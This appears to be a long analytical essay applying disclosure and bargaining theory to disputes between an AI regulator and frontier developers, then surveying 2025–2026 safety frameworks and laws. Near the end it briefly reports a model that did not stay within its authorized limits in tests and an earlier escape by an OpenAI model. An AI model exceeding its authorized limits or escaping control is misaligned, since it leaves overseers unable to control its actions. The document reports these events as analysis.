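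Leaving precedent to whichever cases happen to reach court is also a problem. Marc Galanter observed in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that litigants who are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favorable rule. A frontier developer that expects many disputes could do this, and so could a regulator. A regulator that wants a useful precedent may therefore have to choose a case for that purpose and refuse a good settlement offer, which is hard for an official who will be blamed for losing.

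## When voluntary disclosure prevents a contest and when it fails

The developer knows whether it is risk-tolerant or cautious, so it could try to prevent a contest by telling the regulator. Whether this helps depends on whether the regulator can verify the claim and how it uses the information.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements, such as "We will take this to the highest court," that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Suppose the regulator believed this claim and waived 18 tests for any developer that made it and 9 for the rest. Every cautious developer would then make the claim to avoid nine more tests. Foreseeing this, the regulator ignores the claim and offers to waive 9 tests as before, so a tolerant developer that was telling the truth still ends up in a contest.

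In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian worked out how far bargainers will exaggerate when a formula turns their stated preferences into a settlement. One such formula, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the settlement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility over having no agreement. When the sides are dividing a sum of money, this formula gives less to the more risk-averse side. Crawford and Varian showed that each side does best to claim to be risk-neutral, if the rules don't let it claim to enjoy risk. Under this formula, a cautious developer would get about 15 of the 40 tests waived if it reported its true utility function, and 20 if it claimed to be risk-neutral. Joel Sobel extended the analysis in 1981 to bargains over several goods.

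Cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) discusses a 1989 model by Matthews in which one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it. The side with the veto has a favorite policy, and cheap talk can sort its possible types into at most two groups. In the dispute over the forty tests, both types of developer want as many tests waived as possible, so cheap talk can't separate them.

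A developer could try to make its claim more believable by spending money. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2013) describes a model in which plaintiffs can pay for case preparation before settlement talks. The plaintiffs who pay mostly have large damages, but some with smaller damages also pay to look stronger, so bluffing doesn't disappear. Risk tolerance is harder to demonstrate this way, because risk-averse and risk-acceptant developers may both spend less on lawyers than a risk-neutral one.

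Another costly signal is to accept a penalty for losing. *Information Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* reports an online experiment with 2,041 participants in which the side that knew the strength of its case could commit to paying extra if it lost at trial. A side with a strong case risks little by making this promise because it is unlikely to lose. But the tolerant and cautious developers are equally likely to lose. The tolerant one minds the gamble less, so it might accept a penalty that the cautious one would refuse. However, the penalty would also make a contest worth less to the tolerant developer, so a regulator making a final offer could waive fewer tests and still have its offer accepted.

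### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose the developer has evidence that it can withhold but can't fake, such as board minutes approving a long lawsuit or a contract with an investor who will pay its legal bills. Such documents are imperfect proof of risk tolerance, since a board can change its mind, but they are harder to invent than a threat. Developers' published safety policies don't serve this purpose because they cover tolerance for model risk.

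Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that the ability to prove the truth can lead everyone to reveal it. Suppose an asset is worth 10, 20, 30 or 40, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 25. Sellers with assets worth 30 or 40 would do better to prove their value. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller's asset is worth 10 or 20 and pay only 15, so the seller with an asset worth 20 also discloses. Only the seller with the worst asset stays silent, and buyers infer that it is worth 10. This chain of reasoning is called unraveling.

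The same can happen with the forty tests if the developer gets part of the gain from avoiding a contest. Suppose a norm of fairness leads the regulator to split that gain equally with whichever type of developer it thinks it faces. It then waives 20 tests (a share of 0.50) if it knows the developer is tolerant, and between 15 and 16 (about 0.39) if it knows the developer is cautious. If it doesn't know the type, it makes the lower of these two offers unless it thinks the probability that the developer is tolerant is above 0.69.

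If the types are equally likely and no developer discloses its type, the regulator makes the lower offer, and a tolerant developer refuses it and gets 0.45 from a contest. If the tolerant developer proves its type, it gets 0.50 instead, a gain of two tests. The regulator can then infer that a developer that stays silent is cautious. The cautious developer gets 0.39 with or without disclosure. Disclosure therefore prevents all contests, and the regulator also gains an average of one test per dispute.

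If the regulator already thinks the developer is probably tolerant, it waives 20 tests for everyone, so a tolerant developer has no need to prove its tolerance. A tolerant developer that does so anyway gains nothing, but a developer that stays silent then looks cautious, and the regulator waives between four and five fewer tests for it.

The tolerant developer's gain from disclosing equals half of what a contest would destroy, so developers have more reason to disclose when contests are expensive. The gain is 0.05 in the original example, but it would be 0.25, or ten tests, if both sides were risk-neutral and spent as much on lawyers as they do in Tullock's contest.

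### What can stop a developer from disclosing

Disclosure may cost a developer more than the developer gains from it. A tolerant developer will pay at most 0.05 to prove its type, and the cost of disclosure includes management time, legal advice and any harm from competitors reading the documents. If the total is 0.07, the developer stays silent and goes to a contest, even though avoiding the contest would save the two sides 0.1 in total. The regulator gains 0.05 from avoiding the contest, so it could solve this by paying 0.03 of the disclosure cost.

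The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent party may have no evidence to show. If the two types are equally likely but only 60% of tolerant developers have proof, those with proof disclose it and the other tolerant developers still end up in contests. Contests then happen in 20% of disputes instead of 50%. A lack of proof among tolerant developers can also help cautious ones. Suppose nine in ten developers are tolerant and half of those have proof. If all those with proof disclose it, a silent developer is still about 82% likely to be tolerant. The regulator then waives 20 tests for silent developers, and a cautious developer benefits because the regulator can't distinguish it from a tolerant one without proof.

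In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine these two obstacles in one theory by assuming that disclosure has a random cost that only the informed party knows. Dye's model is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite, because having no evidence is like facing an infinite cost of showing it. When they fitted the theory to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a lot.

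Bertomeu and colleagues also dispute the common claim that any cost of disclosure will keep some people silent. If silence might conceal a very large loss, buyers pay a silent seller so little that almost any seller would rather bear the cost of disclosing. This effect is less likely to help with the forty tests, because a tolerant developer can always fall back on a contest worth 0.45, so it never gains more than 0.05 by disclosing.

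Evidence of risk tolerance may also reveal a weakness in the developer's case. The board minutes that approve a lawsuit might include the lawyers' doubts about winning it. If the regulator reads them and the developer's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.4, an equal split of the gain from avoiding a contest gives the developer only 0.41, less than the 0.45 it would have got from a contest if it had disclosed nothing. A drop of about six percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to cancel the gain from disclosing.

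The regulator might also make stricter demands of a developer that discloses a high risk tolerance. It may assume that a company willing to take risks in court is also willing to take risks with its models, although the two need not go together. Suppose it uses a separate legal power to impose additional monitoring, which lowers the developer's payoff by 0.08. Disclosing would then leave the tolerant developer 0.03 worse off instead of 0.05 better off, so it stays silent and fights in court.

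Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, study when complete disclosure is possible in a wide range of games, including ones where several players have evidence. Ali and colleagues use a condition from this work, which requires every vague statement to have a "worst-case type", meaning a type that nobody who could make the statement would want to be mistaken for. Silence counts as the vaguest statement. In the version without additional monitoring, the cautious type is the worst case, because a tolerant developer doesn't want the regulator to think it is cautious.

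Additional monitoring breaks this condition. If the regulator takes silence as a sign of caution, a tolerant developer can stay silent, refuse the low offer and get 0.45 from a contest instead of the 0.42 it would get by disclosing. If the regulator takes silence as a sign of tolerance, a cautious developer can stay silent and get 0.42 instead of 0.39. Each type would rather be mistaken for the other, so full disclosure fails however the regulator interprets silence. Hagenbach and colleagues also show that in some games full disclosure is possible only if the evidence is rich enough. Here, a tolerant developer must be able to prove that it isn't cautious.

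Others may also learn from the disclosure. Daughety and Reinganum discuss a model from 2002 in which a defendant worries that a settlement will attract another plaintiff. The defendant will pay more if the settlement is confidential, so the plaintiff can profitably settle with more types of defendant. A tolerant developer may be happy for other regulators to know it is willing to fight. A cautious one has more reason to want secrecy, because the next regulator could also start by offering to waive only 9 tests.

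In another model by Daughety and Reinganum, the plaintiff's settlement demand can be used as evidence at trial. This gives her more reason to inflate it, because she wants to persuade the judge as well as the defendant, and the defendant responds by refusing more often. They find that making these demands inadmissible reduces the expected number of trials when the judge can't be sure of seeing the true damages.

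### When the regulator has the last word

Without the assumption of an equal split, a tolerant developer may gain nothing by disclosing. A regulator that can make one final offer will waive only 18 tests for a developer it knows to be tolerant. The developer then gets 0.45 whether or not it discloses, so even a tiny drawback is enough to deter it from disclosing.

Ali and colleagues study this problem in general, using examples such as a buyer who can prove to a seller how much she values a product. If she does, the seller charges her exactly that amount, so she gains nothing from the purchase. They show that the usual argument for unraveling fails in such cases. Full disclosure is still possible, but so are silence and many kinds of partial disclosure. Under their assumptions, voluntary disclosure can produce almost exactly the same average payoffs as any rule for revealing information that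 the informed party could commit to in advance.

Partial disclosure can be better for both sides than full disclosure or none. In the earlier case with many types, the developer's reservation share can be anywhere between 9 and 18 waived tests, and the regulator offers to waive about 15.5. If each developer proves only whether its reservation share is above or below 15.5, the regulator's best response is to waive 15.5 tests for the lower group and 18 for the higher group, and every developer accepts.

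| What the developer reveals | Chance of a contest | Regulator's average share (in tests) | Developer's average share (in tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 22.7 | 15.8 |
| Which of the two groups it is in | 0% | 23.8 | 16.2 |
| Its exact reservation share | 0% | 26.5 | 13.5 |

The developer's average counts each contest at its certainty equivalent. Nobody is worse off when developers reveal only which of the two groups they belong to instead of staying silent. The lower group gets the same offer as under silence, and the higher group gets a settlement at least as good as a contest. Full disclosure also avoids every contest, but the regulator then takes the whole gain from avoiding them, and cautious developers lose the most.

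All three rows can be equilibria. If a developer makes an unexpected disclosure, the regulator can assume that it has the lowest reservation share consistent with the evidence and offer only that share, so the developer gains nothing by departing from what the others do. Because more than one equilibrium is possible, the effect of a law that permits disclosure is hard to predict. Developers would be better off than under silence if they settled on the two groups, but worse off if the regulator came to expect exact figures from everyone.

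Ali and colleagues see the same difficulty in insurance. In 2008, the US Congress banned health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that people would feel compelled to disclose them. A similar ban on using evidence of risk tolerance would protect cautious developers from having to disclose theirs, but contests would continue.

### When more information leads to more contests

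A regulator that learns the developer's exact type can avoid a contest, but learning only a little about it may not help. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows this in a model of war where a country makes a final offer without knowing its own chance of winning. At first, the country considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the two sides' combined costs of war are a fraction C of the value of what they are fighting over, war follows with probability 1 − C.

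The country then receives a piece of news, such as the result of a skirmish. Bad news makes it less sure of winning, so it demands less. But the news also means that its opponent is probably stronger than it had thought, and the opponent may reject even the smaller demand. The probability of war after bad news is 1 − 4C², which is higher than before if C is below a quarter. If C is 0.1, for example, bad news raises the risk from 90% to 96%. Good news reduces it to about 82%, so the average risk falls slightly, to 89%. But the news is bad half the time, and it then makes war more likely even though it is true and leaves the country less uncertain.

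More signals don't necessarily remove the risk of war. For any given number of signals, Fey finds costs of war at which they will very probably increase the risk. With a single signal, letting the country make an earlier offer doesn't change the result, because every type of opponent refuses that offer and waits. If the country keeps learning indefinitely, the risk eventually disappears.

Fey's model is about the chance of winning, but something similar can happen with risk tolerance. Suppose the regulator, which makes the final offer, thinks the developer is tolerant with probability 0.75. It waives 18 tests, enough that either type of developer accepts, so there are no contests. The regulator then learns more about the developer's type from a leaked memo, which moves its estimate to 0.6 or 0.9 with equal probability. At 0.9 it still waives 18 tests. At 0.6 it offers to waive only 9, and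 the developer refuses 60% of the time. The memo has raised the overall chance of a contest from zero to 30%.

On average, the regulator still gains a little over half a test from the memo, while the developer loses about three times as much because a cautious developer sometimes has 9 tests waived instead of 18. If the memo had revealed the developer's type with certainty, there would have been no contests. A rule requiring developers to publish some evidence about their willingness to litigate could therefore be worse than no rule if the evidence is too weak to identify bold developers.

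### Disclosure by the regulator

The regulator could also disclose its own tolerance for enforcement risk. If the contest has fixed odds, this disclosure matters mainly when the developer makes the offer, because a risk-tolerant developer that believes the regulator is cautious may ask it to waive 31 tests.

A risk-neutral regulator then faces the same disclosure choice as the tolerant developer, with the roles reversed. If the regulator can prove that it is willing to go to court, and the developer then splits the gain from avoiding a contest, the regulator gets 0.50 instead of 0.45. If the developer keeps the whole gain, the regulator still gets 0.45 and has no reason to disclose.

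Unlike a company, a public agency deals with many developers, so it can reuse the same evidence that it is willing to litigate. But it can't easily hide how willing it is, because legislators often debate its budget in public and anyone can count the cases it has brought. This helps an agency that is willing to litigate, but if the agency is reluctant, every developer can see that.

The agency also has to decide whether to disclose the strength of its case. Disclosing strong evidence might persuade an overconfident developer to settle, but it would also give the developer's lawyers time to prepare a reply. Fey's result is another reason for care, because partial information about the odds can make a contest more likely.

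### Disclosure with conditions attached

Some of these problems would disappear if a party could withhold its information until the other side had committed to using it in a certain way. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. The first country proposes a division of territory without knowing whether the second country's army is strong or weak. The second country could admit inspectors to prove that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then launch a surprise attack there.

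Inspections would prove that the second country's army is strong, but they would also reveal its weak point. Without inspections, the first country won't attempt a surprise attack, because it would have to guess where the weak point is, and a wrong guess would hurt it more than a correct one would help. A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer and war follows, even though the second country could have proved its strength.

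In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, the second country admits inspectors only if the first has already committed not to exploit the weak point and to offer a fair division. Each side hands its decisions to a "commitment device", which could be a computer program that reads the other side's program. The device discloses its owner's information only if the other device will keep to the agreed terms. Otherwise, it withholds the information and carries out a punishment, such as going to war.

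They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each type at least as much as it could expect if the other side set out to punish it. Some of these outcomes have no wasteful conflict. Unlike the clerk's rule in the revelation principle, the terms don't have to discourage lies, because the parties verify each other's information.

In the dispute over the 40 tests, the regulator could commit to waiving 20 tests for any developer that proves it is tolerant and 9 for every other developer, and promise not to use the evidence for any other purpose. There would then be no contests. If the types are equally likely, the tolerant developer gains 2 tests compared with a contest, and the regulator gains 1 test on average. The cautious developer gets the same 9 waivers as under the regulator's usual low offer.

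The regulator would be less willing to commit to an equal split with both types of developer. That would give it an average share of 0.556, while its usual low offer gives it 0.6125, even after subtracting losses from contests. If the regulator is free to make a final offer, conditional disclosure has to leave it with at least 0.6125.

The terms also have to be binding. Once the tolerant developer has shown its evidence, the regulator would rather waive 18 tests than 20, and a developer that expects this has no reason to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that the abilities they assume are "inaccessible to current systems" and treat their result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

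A regulator can sign a confidentiality agreement, or a mediator could read the board minutes and tell the regulator only which type the developer is. The mediator is probably safer, because officials who have read the lawyers' doubts can't forget them when they prepare for court. Under either arrangement, a regulator should not promise to ignore evidence that a model is dangerous, so a developer whose documents contain such evidence may still prefer to withhold them.

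### Experiments on disclosure

Experiments support the distinction between proof and unverifiable claims. *An Empirical Analysis of Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2004) reports experiments in which people bargained as plaintiffs and defendants, and only the plaintiff knew how strong the case was. When plaintiffs could prove its strength at no cost, those with strong cases usually did, and they had significantly fewer disputes. When plaintiffs could only make claims, defendants gave the claims some weight, but plaintiffs with strong cases had no fewer disputes.

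*Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2015) reports a later experiment in which the uninformed side made the offer and disclosure cost money. This setup is close to the regulator's final offer. Plaintiffs with strong cases disclosed 42% of the time, although in theory none should, because the defendant would keep the whole gain from settling. They roughly broke even, apparently because defendants cared about fairness and let them keep some of the gain. A tolerant developer might therefore gain more from disclosure than the theory predicts, if officials are as fair-minded as the defendants in the experiment.

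People don't always treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simple game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who withheld information had accurate beliefs, on average, about how receivers would react, and those beliefs strongly predicted how much they withheld.

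A cautious developer could exploit a regulator that makes this mistake. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking that 75% of developers are tolerant, and every tolerant developer proves it, so a silent developer must be cautious. A regulator that still thinks there is a 75% chance the silent developer is tolerant will waive 20 tests under the equal split, instead of between 15 and 16. The mistake doesn't cause a contest, but the regulator gives up four or five extra tests. A regulator that sees many cases may learn to avoid the mistake, but a new agency has had little feedback to learn from.

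Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, tested games in which players could disclose part of what they knew. They represented the informed player's incentives as a graph, which can contain a cycle when types want to pass for one another. The two types of developer want this when the regulator responds to boldness with more monitoring. Informed players whose interests matched the uninformed player's disclosed everything, while the others made vague statements. Uninformed players did better in games without a cycle, and informed players did better in games with one.

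Companies may also use AI systems to negotiate for them. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in several kinds of bargaining, including price negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Copies of the same model played both sides and exchanged two, four or six messages. With "coarse" information, they knew only whether some price would benefit both sides. With "full" information, they knew the seller's cost and how much the buyer valued the item.

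Full information often led to more agreements but made some of them much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 (one side took the whole gain) to 1 (the two sides split it equally).

| Model and number of messages | Agreement rate, coarse → full information | Average equality score of agreements, coarse → full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% → 93% | 0.84 → 0.24 |
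| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% → 100% | 0.89 → 0.17 |

With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses, as in the regulator's final offer. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer took 69% of the gain on average with coarse information and 97% with full information. Sellers that responded took 27% with coarse information and less than 1% with full information. So disclosure mostly helped whichever side made the offer, as Ali and colleagues' theory would suggest.

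Longer conversations made the results more equal for several models. With full information, the average equality score of Claude Opus 5.5's agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. But GPT-5.1 often waited in six-message negotiations, making an offer at the last possible moment 57% of the time with full information, compared with 17% with coarse information. In about three-quarters of these last offers with full information, it asked for a larger share than in its previous proposal.

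These results don't directly show whether an AI negotiator would choose to disclose, because the experimenters decided what each side knew from the start. The hidden information was also about costs and values, not attitudes to risk. Still, the results suggest that a developer should consider who will make the last offer before it reveals what it would accept. In another experiment, where the models traded several goods, a mediator with full information found nearly the best possible trades. When the models negotiated the same trades directly, they did better with coarse information.

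## What developers and regulators now disclose

Frontier developers publish a good deal about the risks they will take with their models, and a regulator can learn something from these disclosures. They publish almost nothing about how much enforcement risk they will tolerate. A regulator has to infer that from other behavior, such as refusing to sign a code or keeping a promise out of a document that a court can enforce.

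### Thresholds in words and numbers

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could withhold commercially sensitive details, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

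Anthropic already had such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have since served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. The threshold for automated research is closer to a measurement. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI was plausibly making AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate. For example, if "effective" computing power normally grew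 ninefold a year, twice that rate would be 81-fold a year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would want that its safeguards against misuse work.

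Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", which are also mostly descriptions.

| Developer | What it promises when a model crosses a threshold | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To report publicly on the risks and its safeguards; to delay only in certain competitive situations | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission |
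| OpenAI | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Stronger security for the model's weights and an internal safety review before release | Google DeepMind itself |

None of these companies states what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its main conclusions in words. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having harmful goals of its own) "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". A company could call a catastrophe very unlikely whether it put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

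Economists can express risk tolerance as a number. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment at its expected return minus λσ, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the return and λ (lambda) is the investor's aversion to risk. The formula can also describe the dispute over the forty tests. A contest is equally likely to leave the developer with 0.9 of the stake or nothing, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.45. The tolerant developer's reservation share of 0.45 corresponds to λ = 0, and the cautious developer's 0.225 to λ = 0.5.

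If developers published a λ for lawsuits and the regulator could trust it, the regulator would know how many tests to waive. But a cautious developer would want to report zero. Tomei and colleagues also think firms may underestimate their own λ when enthusiasm for AI is high, so even an honest figure could be wrong.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A threshold is better evidence of a company's tolerance for model risk if crossing it commits the company to a burdensome response. Anthropic's policy used to work this way. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the right protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

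Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. In its view, if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

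Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, and an outsider would find it even harder to show that the company had broken the promise. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

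The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the policy change on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

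Some of that impression came from conversations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. The original text was less emphatic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage in which the system of safety levels only "implicitly" required a temporary pause.

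Changing the text required a board decision and drew a lot of criticism, but Anthropic wasn't fined. Anthropic's leaders may have become more willing to risk a catastrophe, or they may have kept the same preferences and become more pessimistic about their rivals. Either way, a regulator can no longer treat the company's limits as fixed, because those limits depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's limits also depend on what its rivals release. Under its earlier rules, it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment to its limits.

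Smaller revisions can also be revealing. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026, and explains the changes on a public page. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, because the company thought the old one encouraged rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied a stricter security standard, the company dropped the requirement that the standard prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Both changes may have been sensible, but if a company revises its limits as it approaches them, the regulator cannot tell from those limits where the company would stop.

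In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a steady overall rate of progress would not cross its threshold for automated research, even if AI was greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it down. But in an update on 10 November, the company told investors to consider the threshold reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. In a stock market filing dated 2 November, it had warned them that it might be approaching the threshold.

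This admission is stronger evidence than most of what a company says about itself. A false statement to investors can lead to legal liability. Under Anthropic's own policy, the admission also means that at least one outside reviewer must now see the full version of any risk report that covers models past this threshold and has significant redactions.

### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before and was sharing it to be transparent with the public and with safety and security experts. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and cited it, together with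 the Hugging Face attack, as a reason to strengthen OpenAI's safeguards at every stage of training. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

OpenAI had reasons not to make this announcement. Its own framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and the label was bound to interest regulators who were already looking into the Hugging Face attack. An admission that hurts the company making it is easier to believe than reassurance, but a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, makes this complaint about Anthropic, whose warnings it treats as a repeat of what AI companies have been saying since 2019. A skeptic could make the same complaint about Astra.

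The release that followed shows that when a model reaches the Critical level of danger, OpenAI adds safeguards and decides for itself whether they are good enough, rather than stopping. A regulator that read the label as the company's maximum tolerance for model risk would have misunderstood it.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Giving up a planned release costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a published threshold.

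OpenAI's reason for caution is still unclear. It may have feared that the model would do serious harm. But California's attorney general had opened his investigation that month, and another escape by an OpenAI model would have strengthened his case, so a company that feared court but cared little about catastrophe could have made the same decision. OpenAI also had a flagship model less than a month old to sell in the meantime. The regulator in the dispute over the forty tests would want to know which reason mattered most, because only a fear of court would make the company likely to settle for fewer waived tests.

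### Signing or refusing the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to explain how they decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, they must reduce them before going ahead.

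A signatory to the code still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify its choice to the AI Office, which receives the full framework. The public may get only a summary. The regulator therefore gets better evidence of a company's tolerance for model risk than the company's website provides, though that evidence still mixes what the company believes about its models with how much danger it accepts.

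Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

A company can legally refuse to sign the code, since it can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. It gives up some protection by refusing, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A company that refuses may therefore be less afraid of an enforcement dispute. But it may also have refused because it objects to the code's copyright rules, thinks its own safety methods are better, or expects to release little in Europe.

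Suppose that 30% of tolerant developers and 10% of cautious ones would refuse to sign, and that the two types are equally common. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer is tolerant from 50% to 75%. This is above the 69% at which the regulator in the example waives 18 tests instead of 9, so refusing helps a developer in later negotiations. Some cautious developers would therefore refuse in order to look tolerant. If the share of cautious developers refusing rose from 10% to just 14%, the probability after a refusal would fall below 69% and the regulator would go back to waiving 9 tests. Refusal remains a useful signal only if it harms cautious developers enough to deter most of them.

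### When publication is compulsory

Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do to reduce it. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The law doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident or require developers to state one.

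A developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer therefore risks much less by revising a promise than by breaking it, and a vague promise is hard to break. A developer that fears litigation has a reason to write a cautious-sounding framework with few precise commitments, while a bolder one can accept the risk of being specific. A regulator that sees precise commitments thus has reason to think the developer is less afraid of litigation.

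Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. A regulator can compare the two kinds of document to find promises that appear only in the voluntary one, which the company may not want to defend in court. Voluntary documents are still partly subject to the law, since SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

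New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

Before these laws, a company that published no framework invited suspicion, for the same reason that buyers distrust a seller who won't prove what an asset is worth. Now every large developer has to publish one, so having a framework no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. What companies leave out could still be informative, but they may have legitimate reasons for leaving it out. SB 53 lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

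Suppose that careful and careless developers are equally common and that every careless one redacts its estimate of a certain risk. If no careful developer redacted its estimate, the regulator could infer that any developer that did was careless. But if 60% of careful developers also redact theirs to protect trade secrets, the chance that a developer that redacts is careless is only five in eight. The regulator therefore learns little from a redaction unless someone it trusts can read the redacted estimate.

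### Letting outsiders look

Tomei and colleagues see audits as a compromise between secrecy, which protects a system but prevents scrutiny, and full disclosure, which may give away valuable technology. An auditor can examine the unredacted evidence and publish only a conclusion. This works only if the auditor knows the field and is independent enough to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

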